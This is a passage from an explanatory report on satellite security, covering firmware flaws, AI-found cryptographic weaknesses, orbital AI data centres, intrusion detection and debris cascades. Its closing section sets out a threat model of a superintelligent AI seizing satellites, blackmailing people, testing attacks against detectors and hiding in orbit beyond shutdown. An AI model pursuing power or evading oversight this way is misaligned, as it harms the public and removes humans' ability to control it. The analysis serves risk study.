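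The 87 papers record what academics have studied rather than what attackers do. Satellite navigation signals were the most frequent target, and Castanon Remy and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers need only a cheap radio to attack them. Their conclusion about the ground segment is therefore best read as a judgement about which route works, not about how often anyone has used it.

### What researchers found in real satellites

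For a long time, few outsiders could check flight software because its makers kept it secret. After long negotiations, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security obtained the firmware of three satellites in low orbit: the Estonian student satellite ESTCube-1, the European Space Agency's test satellite OPS-SAT, and the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop. They published their results in 2023.

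CPS-VO's *Satellite Security Lags Decades Behind the State of the Art* reports 13 flaws in the satellites that researchers studied, including command interfaces with no protection against strangers. The satellites lacked safeguards that phones and laptops have, such as the separation of code and data, which keeps a computer from running an attacker's data as if it were a program. The researchers showed that they could cut the satellites off from ground control, and that an attacker could gain lasting control. They worked with copies of the firmware and did not attack the satellites in orbit.

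The researchers also surveyed 19 professionals who had worked on a total of 132 satellites. Keeping the command format secret was as common a protection as encryption. One respondent wrote, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one". Secrecy offered some protection when only large operators could afford a ground station, but cloud companies now rent out time on theirs, and a hobbyist can build a simple one.

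In April 2023, a team from the French defence company Thales carried out a rare attack on a satellite in flight. With the agency's permission, the team broke into OPS-SAT's onboard computer and altered images from the satellite's camera. The agency could have retaken control of the satellite at any time. The team started with the access given to outside experimenters, so an attacker without it would have had more to do.

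Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond these three research satellites. In *SatBleed*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined the ready-made radio modules that small missions buy. The rest of the satellite tends to accept whatever the module passes on. They found severe flaws, compared their results with public telemetry and inferred that at least 28 missions in orbit were open to a hostile takeover. They did not test those missions, so some operators may have added a check behind the radio.

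Student satellites are also vulnerable. *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (2025) describes an audit of the code of three American university satellite clubs. All three clubs' code had flaws that someone on the ground could exploit without special access.

Flaws inside a satellite matter more when its parts come from many suppliers. According to *SpyChain* (2025), small satellites rely heavily on other companies' hardware, and the system that carries messages between their onboard programs lacks authentication. One tampered part could therefore send commands to the others. A report on the news page of CYSAT, a European space security conference, describes a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns a satellite) that checked new firmware, but not with a cryptographic signature.

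CYSAT also reports that the engineering association IEEE has approved a design standard for secure satellites. The standard can help with satellites not yet built, but does little for those already in orbit.

### How often attackers go after satellites

In *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, Clémence Poirier (2026), a space security researcher, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025 by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources.

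The 407 attacks were against the space sector as a whole, which includes agencies' public websites, manufacturers' office networks and companies that sell satellite internet, none of which necessarily gives access to a satellite's controls. In Poirier's earlier study of the war in Ukraine, most of the operations were attempts to overload websites and online services. The total does not measure how many attackers, if any, came close to commanding a satellite.

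Her method probably finds some kinds of attack much more easily than others. Activists announce their successes on Telegram, sometimes exaggerating them, and criminals advertise stolen data on forums. A government that had secretly gained access to a control room would not publicize it. The count may therefore include false claims and miss the most serious intrusions.

*Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026) reports a much steeper rise of 400 per cent, or five times as many attacks, after the United States and Israel began military operations in Iran. Multiplying Poirier's figure by five would be a mistake, though, because the two groups of experts may count very different things as an attack.

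The best-known case of outsiders reaching a satellite's controls dates from 2008. A commission that advises the US Congress on China reported in 2011 that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice that year, for at least two minutes in June 2008 and nine in October 2008. The intruders completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent it no commands. The commission suspected that they had entered through a commercial ground station in Norway, whose operator said it had found no sign of a break-in. If the commission was right, this was another attack through the ground segment.

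### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All of these attacks bypassed the cryptography or exploited its absence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These newer algorithms are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.

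Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects two outsiders' assessments of which algorithms are affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, and that RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advises people to assume it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda was reasoning from public statements and Prince was giving cautious advice, so neither confirms which algorithms are affected.

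Both methods are forms of public-key cryptography. The owner keeps one key secret and publishes another, and anyone can use the published key to check the owner's signature. If an attacker could compute the secret key from the published one, they could sign messages as the owner without breaking in anywhere. Assuming that the weaknesses are of this kind, the effects on a satellite would depend on where its operator uses public keys:

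| Part of the system | Usual protection | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Orders sent by radio | A shared secret key | None directly |
| Staff logins and connections to ground stations | Public keys | An intruder could pose as an operator or a server |
| New flight software | Often a public-key signature | An attacker could forge an update |
| Delivery of new secret keys | Varies | If it relies on public keys, an attacker could learn the new ones |

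The radio link may thus be more secure than the office computers behind it. Missions that protect their commands with a shared key commonly use the AES cipher. AI has made some progress against AES too, but the attack in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) works only on a shortened version of the cipher and affects no system in use.

Even for public keys, the danger today is limited because few people know the method. American agencies say the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. But other researchers may make the same discovery, and the NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Old satellite commands would be of little use to these adversaries, because the satellite rejects repeats. A recording of a key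 delivery would be more useful, since it could reveal a key that still works.

### When nobody can change the lock

A robotaxi company can usually replace its cryptography with an over-the-air update. This is harder when a chip contains the key or method that checks the device's software at startup. Engineers call this a hardware root of trust and deliberately make it hard to alter, so that an intruder cannot replace it. The NSA warns that such checks, and the signatures on firmware, may be difficult or impossible to update, and some owners will have to replace the hardware.

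For a car or a wind turbine, that means sending a mechanic with a new part. The owner of a cheap camera or a robot vacuum may have to buy a new one, if they ever learn of the problem. A satellite has to be replaced entirely. A large communications satellite typically works for about 15 years, so one launched in 2026 could still be in use in 2041. Otto reports that US federal agencies must finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2030.

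A satellite that can change its algorithms may still have trouble with the new ones, because their signatures are longer. Today's elliptic-curve signatures commonly take up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, needs 2,420. At 9,600 bits a second, a common speed for small satellites, sending one takes:

- elliptic curve: 64 × 8 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.05 seconds
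- ML-DSA: 2,420 × 8 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 2 seconds

Two seconds hardly matter for a software update, but they would be a nuisance if every command needed a signature, since a satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station in only about ten minutes. Operators can avoid this by keeping shared-key codes for everyday commands and using the long signatures only for updates and new keys.

Builders of new satellites should also avoid building the replacement permanently into hardware. In the same week as the joint announcement, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the matching standard for exchanging keys. Anthropic found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run, Otto reports. Anthropic and OpenAI say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they are keeping secret. The NSA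 advises buyers to demand enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. On a satellite, this extra capacity adds weight and uses electricity, but it is much cheaper than a second launch.

The European Space Agency has been preparing for the change since at least 2019, when one project was proposed. Operators of satellites already in orbit have fewer choices. They can start by switching logins and ground connections to the new standards, because these run on ordinary computers and give an intruder the easiest way in. If a satellite can check software updates only with a broken signature method, its operator could also require a shared-key code for every update, provided the flight software allows it. Otherwise the operator may have to turn off remote updates, which would keep out forged software but leave every other flaw on board unfixed for the rest of the satellite's life.

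## AI computing in large satellite constellations

Some satellites already use AI to decide what to photograph or what to send to Earth. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, detected clouds so that it could discard the pictures they spoiled. In a NASA test in July 2025, a satellite looked ahead along its orbit, found the clouds and worked out within 90 seconds where to point its camera. Starlink's satellites plan their own manoeuvres to avoid collisions, without human intervention, according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026).

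These tasks need only modest computers, but several companies now want to put whole data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful and construction faces no local opposition. In May 2025, a Chinese group launched 12 satellites with AI computers, the first of a planned 2,800. That November, the American company Starcloud launched a test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* describes it as Nvidia's first processor in space. Starcloud used the chip to train a tiny language model and to run one of Google's small models.

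The largest plan is Starmind, SpaceX's proposed constellation of up to one million satellites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, approved it on 25 November 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that each satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres.

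SpaceX intends to start much sooner than that. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer for data centres. The space version, called Kyber Galaxy, fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual size, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy* (Udinmwen, 2026). In a post quoted by the blog KOCPC, Elon Musk gave the last quarter of 2027 as the launch date and promised "significant scale in 2028".

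Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026), which works on the sustainable use of space. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reports that Google and Blue Origin also have programmes. So far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's plan, and no Starmind satellite has flown.

### Why a million satellites is unlikely

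In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects at most a pilot fleet of AI computing satellites. SpaceX has told investors that its goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year will take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket that would carry the satellites. Canales compared four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground.

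He used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the launch problem does not depend on his judgement. Suppose SpaceX used every one of those launches for Starmind until the final deadline:

- launches in 14 years: 14 × 145 = 2,030
- satellites per launch: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,030 ≈ 490
- weight allowed for each, if a Starship lifts 100 tonnes: about 200 kg

A cabinet with 72 such chips weighs more than a tonne on Earth. Regulators could approve more launches, but the number would have to increase many times over.

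Cooling is a weaker objection. SpacePolicyOnline writes that orbital data centres need no water because space is so cold, which is misleading, since a vacuum carries heat away only as radiation. In Nvidia's design, liquid takes the heat from the chips to radiators that unfold in orbit, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, who doubts that it will work well or pay. Suppose a satellite uses 200 kilowatts and its radiators run at 60°C, at which each side gives off about 630 watts per square metre:

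- 200,000 ÷ (2 × 630) ≈ 160 square metres

Heat from the Sun and the Earth would raise this figure, but a satellite 70 metres across has room for large radiators.

SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", although Musk had called the idea a "no-brainer" in January. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) points out that American law requires such warnings and that they protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that SpaceX expects to fail. A pilot fleet seems likely, and even that would raise most of the security problems of orbital computing.

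### Strangers' programs and new models

Unlike an ordinary satellite, a data centre in orbit would run its customers' programs as well as its operator's, and an attacker could become a customer. Software on the shared computer has to keep each customer's program away from other customers' data and from the satellite's controls. Nvidia advertises "built-in multi-tenant isolation" for Vera Rubin, but it wrote that description for data centres on Earth, where staff can unplug a compromised machine.

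The Thales team's break-in on OPS-SAT began with an ordinary experimenter's access, which shows why customers' software should be isolated from a satellite's flight controls. The best protection is a separate flight computer that takes no commands from the computers that run customers' software, much as a robot's safety controller takes none from its language model. An intruder on the customers' computers could still steal data or waste the satellite's power.

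Operators will also want to replace the AI models on board as better ones appear. A large model may take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

- over a radio link of 1 gigabit a second: 8,000 seconds, or about 13 passes of ten minutes over a ground station
- over a laser link of 40 gigabits a second: 200 seconds

A digital signature would block an update from an outsider, but it cannot reveal a backdoor like the Binghamton one if someone planted it before the operator signed the model.

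### Laser links between satellites

SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would rely almost entirely on laser links between satellites and keep radio as a limited backup, including for commands (*Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, 2026). The lasers may also connect to Starlink satellites, which would pass the traffic to the ground (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). If they do, Starmind would share Starlink's weak points, such as the core software that failed in July 2025, and customers would depend on SpaceX, which slowed Ukraine's drones.

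A narrow laser beam between two satellites is very hard to intercept or jam from the ground. The greater risk is that an attacker takes over one satellite, for example through flaws researchers have found in flight software, and uses its lasers to reach the others. Kohli, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, note that encryption keeps out outsiders but not a compromised satellite with valid keys. Such a satellite could discard traffic it should forward, flood its neighbours or attract data that should take another route.

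The proposed defence relies on orbits being predictable. Each satellite measures the distance, speed and direction of its neighbour and compares them with the values expected from the neighbour's published orbit. It combines these with nine measures of the traffic, such as delay and lost data, and raises an alarm when the combination looks unusual. In simulations with ten kinds of attack, the best version caught 99.5 per cent of attacks on a Starlink shell of 1,584 satellites and 94.8 per cent when Starlink and Amazon's network were joined.

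Fewer than 0.7 per cent of its checks on normal traffic gave a false alarm, but a constellation has many links to check. With four lasers per satellite and two satellites sharing each link:

- 1,584 satellites: 3,168 links, or up to 22 false alarms in each round of checks
- 1,000,000 satellites: 2,000,000 links, or up to 14,000

Satellites could wait for several alarms in a row before cutting off a neighbour, but this would give an intruder more time. Kohli and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, so an attacker who studied the detector would probably do better.

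### Hardware out of reach

Being in orbit does protect a computer from one kind of attack, physical tampering. tokay0 broke into Shark's fleet after taking a single vacuum apart, and nobody can do that to a satellite in flight. A thief cannot remove its storage, and a dishonest technician cannot attach a device to it. This may appeal to customers who distrust the staff of ordinary data centres, although people still handle the hardware before launch.

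The same distance also hampers defenders. T-Mobile expelled its intruders by cutting a cable, and Viasat replaced modems its attackers had wiped. An operator locked out of a satellite by an intruder cannot reach it to do either. Builders can add a simple circuit that restores the original software if the satellite has received no valid message from its operator for a set number of days. This would also restore the software's old flaws, so the operator would have to send fixes before the intruder returned.

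### HYDRA and failures that spread

A failure can also spread through a constellation as traffic shifts. If a gateway, a ground station that connects the satellites to the internet, goes down, its traffic moves to other gateways and may overload them. In *HYDRA*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Starlink whose failure would spread furthest this way.

The study was done entirely in simulation. It used the public orbits of about 9,300 Starlink satellites and added ten gateways and 800 groups of users in eight large cities. A simulated attack reduces the capacity of a satellite, a radio beam or a gateway. If the remaining capacity is too small for the traffic, the program removes that part, reroutes the traffic and checks for new overloads, repeating these steps until nothing more fails.

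Each part receives a score:

- score = average share of the network that fails when this part is among the first to go ÷ log(1 + number of its links)

The division raises the score of parts with few links, which engineers might overlook. Gateways and the beams that serve them ranked as the most critical, and their risk changed quickly as satellites moved. At one point the gateways' average score rose 19-fold.

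Some of this result comes from how Yuan and colleagues set up the model. If two parts each bring down 2 per cent of the network, the one with two links scores 1.8 and the one with twenty scores 0.66. The model also has only ten gateways, while Starlink has more than a hundred sites in the United States alone. It sends traffic to a random gateway instead of the nearest one, which strains the network more.

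Yuan and colleagues attacked up to 2 per cent of the parts. Weak attacks caused no significant cascades. In stronger attacks, choosing targets by the new score did 24.1 per cent more damage than choosing the parts with the most or best-connected links, and 8.2 per cent more than choosing those on the most routes. These percentages compare ways of picking targets, not the share of Starlink that would fail. The damage itself was about 1 per cent, apparently of everything in the model, including users' terminals.

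Yuan and colleagues call this "a catastrophic disruption", arguing that the large number of terminals makes the figure look smaller. That may be so, but 1 per cent is weak support for such a strong phrase. Their warning about ground systems is more convincing because it is consistent with how attackers disabled Viasat's modems and with the software fault that stopped Starlink.

### When satellites stop avoiding debris

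Losing control of satellites could do longer-lasting harm than losing their service. In 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one at an altitude of about 790 km, producing more than 2,300 catalogued fragments. About 700 of them are still in orbit, and each can cause another collision.

Most models of debris assume that satellites always avoid it equally well. Gopalan and Honnappa assume instead that tracking and planning fall behind as debris accumulates. In their model, the chance of failing to avoid a fragment is:

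- a + (1 − a) × q ÷ (q + Q)

Here a is the chance of failure when there is almost no debris, q is the amount of debris, and Q is the capacity to deal with warnings. If a is 5 per cent and Q is 10, in the model's own units, the chance of failure rises from 5 per cent with no debris to 52.5 per cent when q is 10 and 90.5 per cent when q is 90.

An orbit can then settle into either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. As launches increase, the orbit may stay clean for a while after passing the tipping point and then jump to the dirty state. Returning to the launch rate just below the tipping point is not enough to clean it up again. More reliable satellites postpone the jump but make the return harder:

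| Chance of failure with almost no debris | Launch rate at the tipping point | Cut in launches needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.04 | 15% |
| 5% | 2.51 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 3.19 | 39% |

The launch rates have no real units because this is a simplified model of a single layer of orbits. The model cannot predict a date or a safe number of satellites.

It does suggest what could follow if operators lost control of many satellites. With little debris around, fragments would hit a satellite that cannot manoeuvre 20 times as often as a controlled satellite that fails to avoid them 5 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that working satellites always avoid each other and dead satellites. That would be too optimistic if an attacker disabled thousands of satellites at once, or made working ones swerve by sending them false warnings.

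Starmind would be especially exposed. The layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March 2026 includes a ring of 11,131 satellites at an altitude of about 725 km:

- 44,600 km ÷ 11,131 ≈ 4 km between neighbours

If an intruder increased one satellite's speed by 1 metre a second, the satellite would drift past about four of its neighbours' positions on every orbit. It would also rise almost 4 km on the far side of the Earth, passing through other rings that are less than 2 km apart.

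SpaceX replies that the system would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every satellite stays within a tube 1 km wide. Satellites could still collide while occupying so little space, because some of Starmind's rings would cross others at the same height, where satellites would approach each other at 8 km a second or more.

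The company's safety record is good. In March, only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. At that rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, writes in Scientific American that even a tiny failure rate leaves many dead satellites in a constellation that large, and that larger satellites are larger targets. Starlink's count of inactive satellites is low partly because it flies low enough for air resistance to remove dead ones within years. At 1,000 km, they could stay in orbit for centuries. According to Canales, the FCC has accepted Starmind's debris plan only below 600 km, while the lowest ring in the March layout is at 686 km.

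### Could an AI take over the world from orbit?

A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost every mental task, might seize satellites to gain power. Some argue that it could cause wide disruption by doing so but could not take over the world with satellites alone.

In this argument, the AI starts from a strong position. It controls hundreds or thousands of commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators, and it can do simple jobs online, such as sending a message or buying shares. It does not control hardened military satellites, and it has no robots, factories or followers on the ground.

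It could then disturb satellite navigation, which guides aircraft and provides the precise time that phone masts and stock exchanges need. It could interrupt broadcasts and cut off ships or islands that have no other connection. By combining pictures, radar and radio signals from many satellites, it could learn secrets and then use them for blackmail or leak them to start a conflict.

Lasting control is harder because people on the ground can recover from losing satellites, but the AI has no way to launch new ones. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communications travel by satellite, and the best atomic clocks can replace GPS time for months. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, a figure Gopalan and Honnappa also cite, which is roughly a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the country. Once the AI reveals itself, operators can shut down ground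 stations and governments can destroy satellites.

The conclusion is persuasive, but some of the steps are weaker than they look. The US military runs GPS, so under the argument's own assumptions the AI would not control it and would have to imitate its signals from commercial satellites. Distance would help, because GPS satellites fly at 20,200 km:

- (20,200 ÷ 550)² ≈ 1,350 times as strong a signal from 550 km, for the same transmitter

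But few commercial satellites have a transmitter for those frequencies, so this disruption would be harder to cause than the argument suggests.

The damage could also last longer. If Gopalan and Honnappa are right about the two stable states, an AI that crashed satellites into each other could spoil an orbit for decades, long after operators had fixed the flaw it used. Shooting down the captured satellites might do the same. In 2007, a Chinese missile test on a single satellite created more than 3,500 pieces of debris, about 2,100 of which are still in orbit. Spoiling an orbit would be a disaster for everyone who uses it, but it would also destroy the AI's own fleet.

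If gateways are the weak point, as HYDRA's results suggest, an AI could disrupt a constellation without capturing hundreds of satellites, and defenders could isolate the constellation by switching the gateways off. Defenders would have to switch off all the gateways at once, because satellites with laser links can route orders around a closed one. They would also have to notice the intrusion, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of simulated attacks offers little assurance against an opponent that can test its methods in advance.

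The argument is based on an AI that runs on the ground and uses satellites as tools. Orbital data centres would change that, because a satellite with 72 AI chips could run a large model itself, beyond the reach of the police or a power cut. The AI could hide there, but its chips would wear out and it could not make new ones.

The most important assumption is that the AI has no help on the ground. If it had robots, human followers or a biological weapon, it could use satellites to choose targets, coordinate an attack and block warnings.
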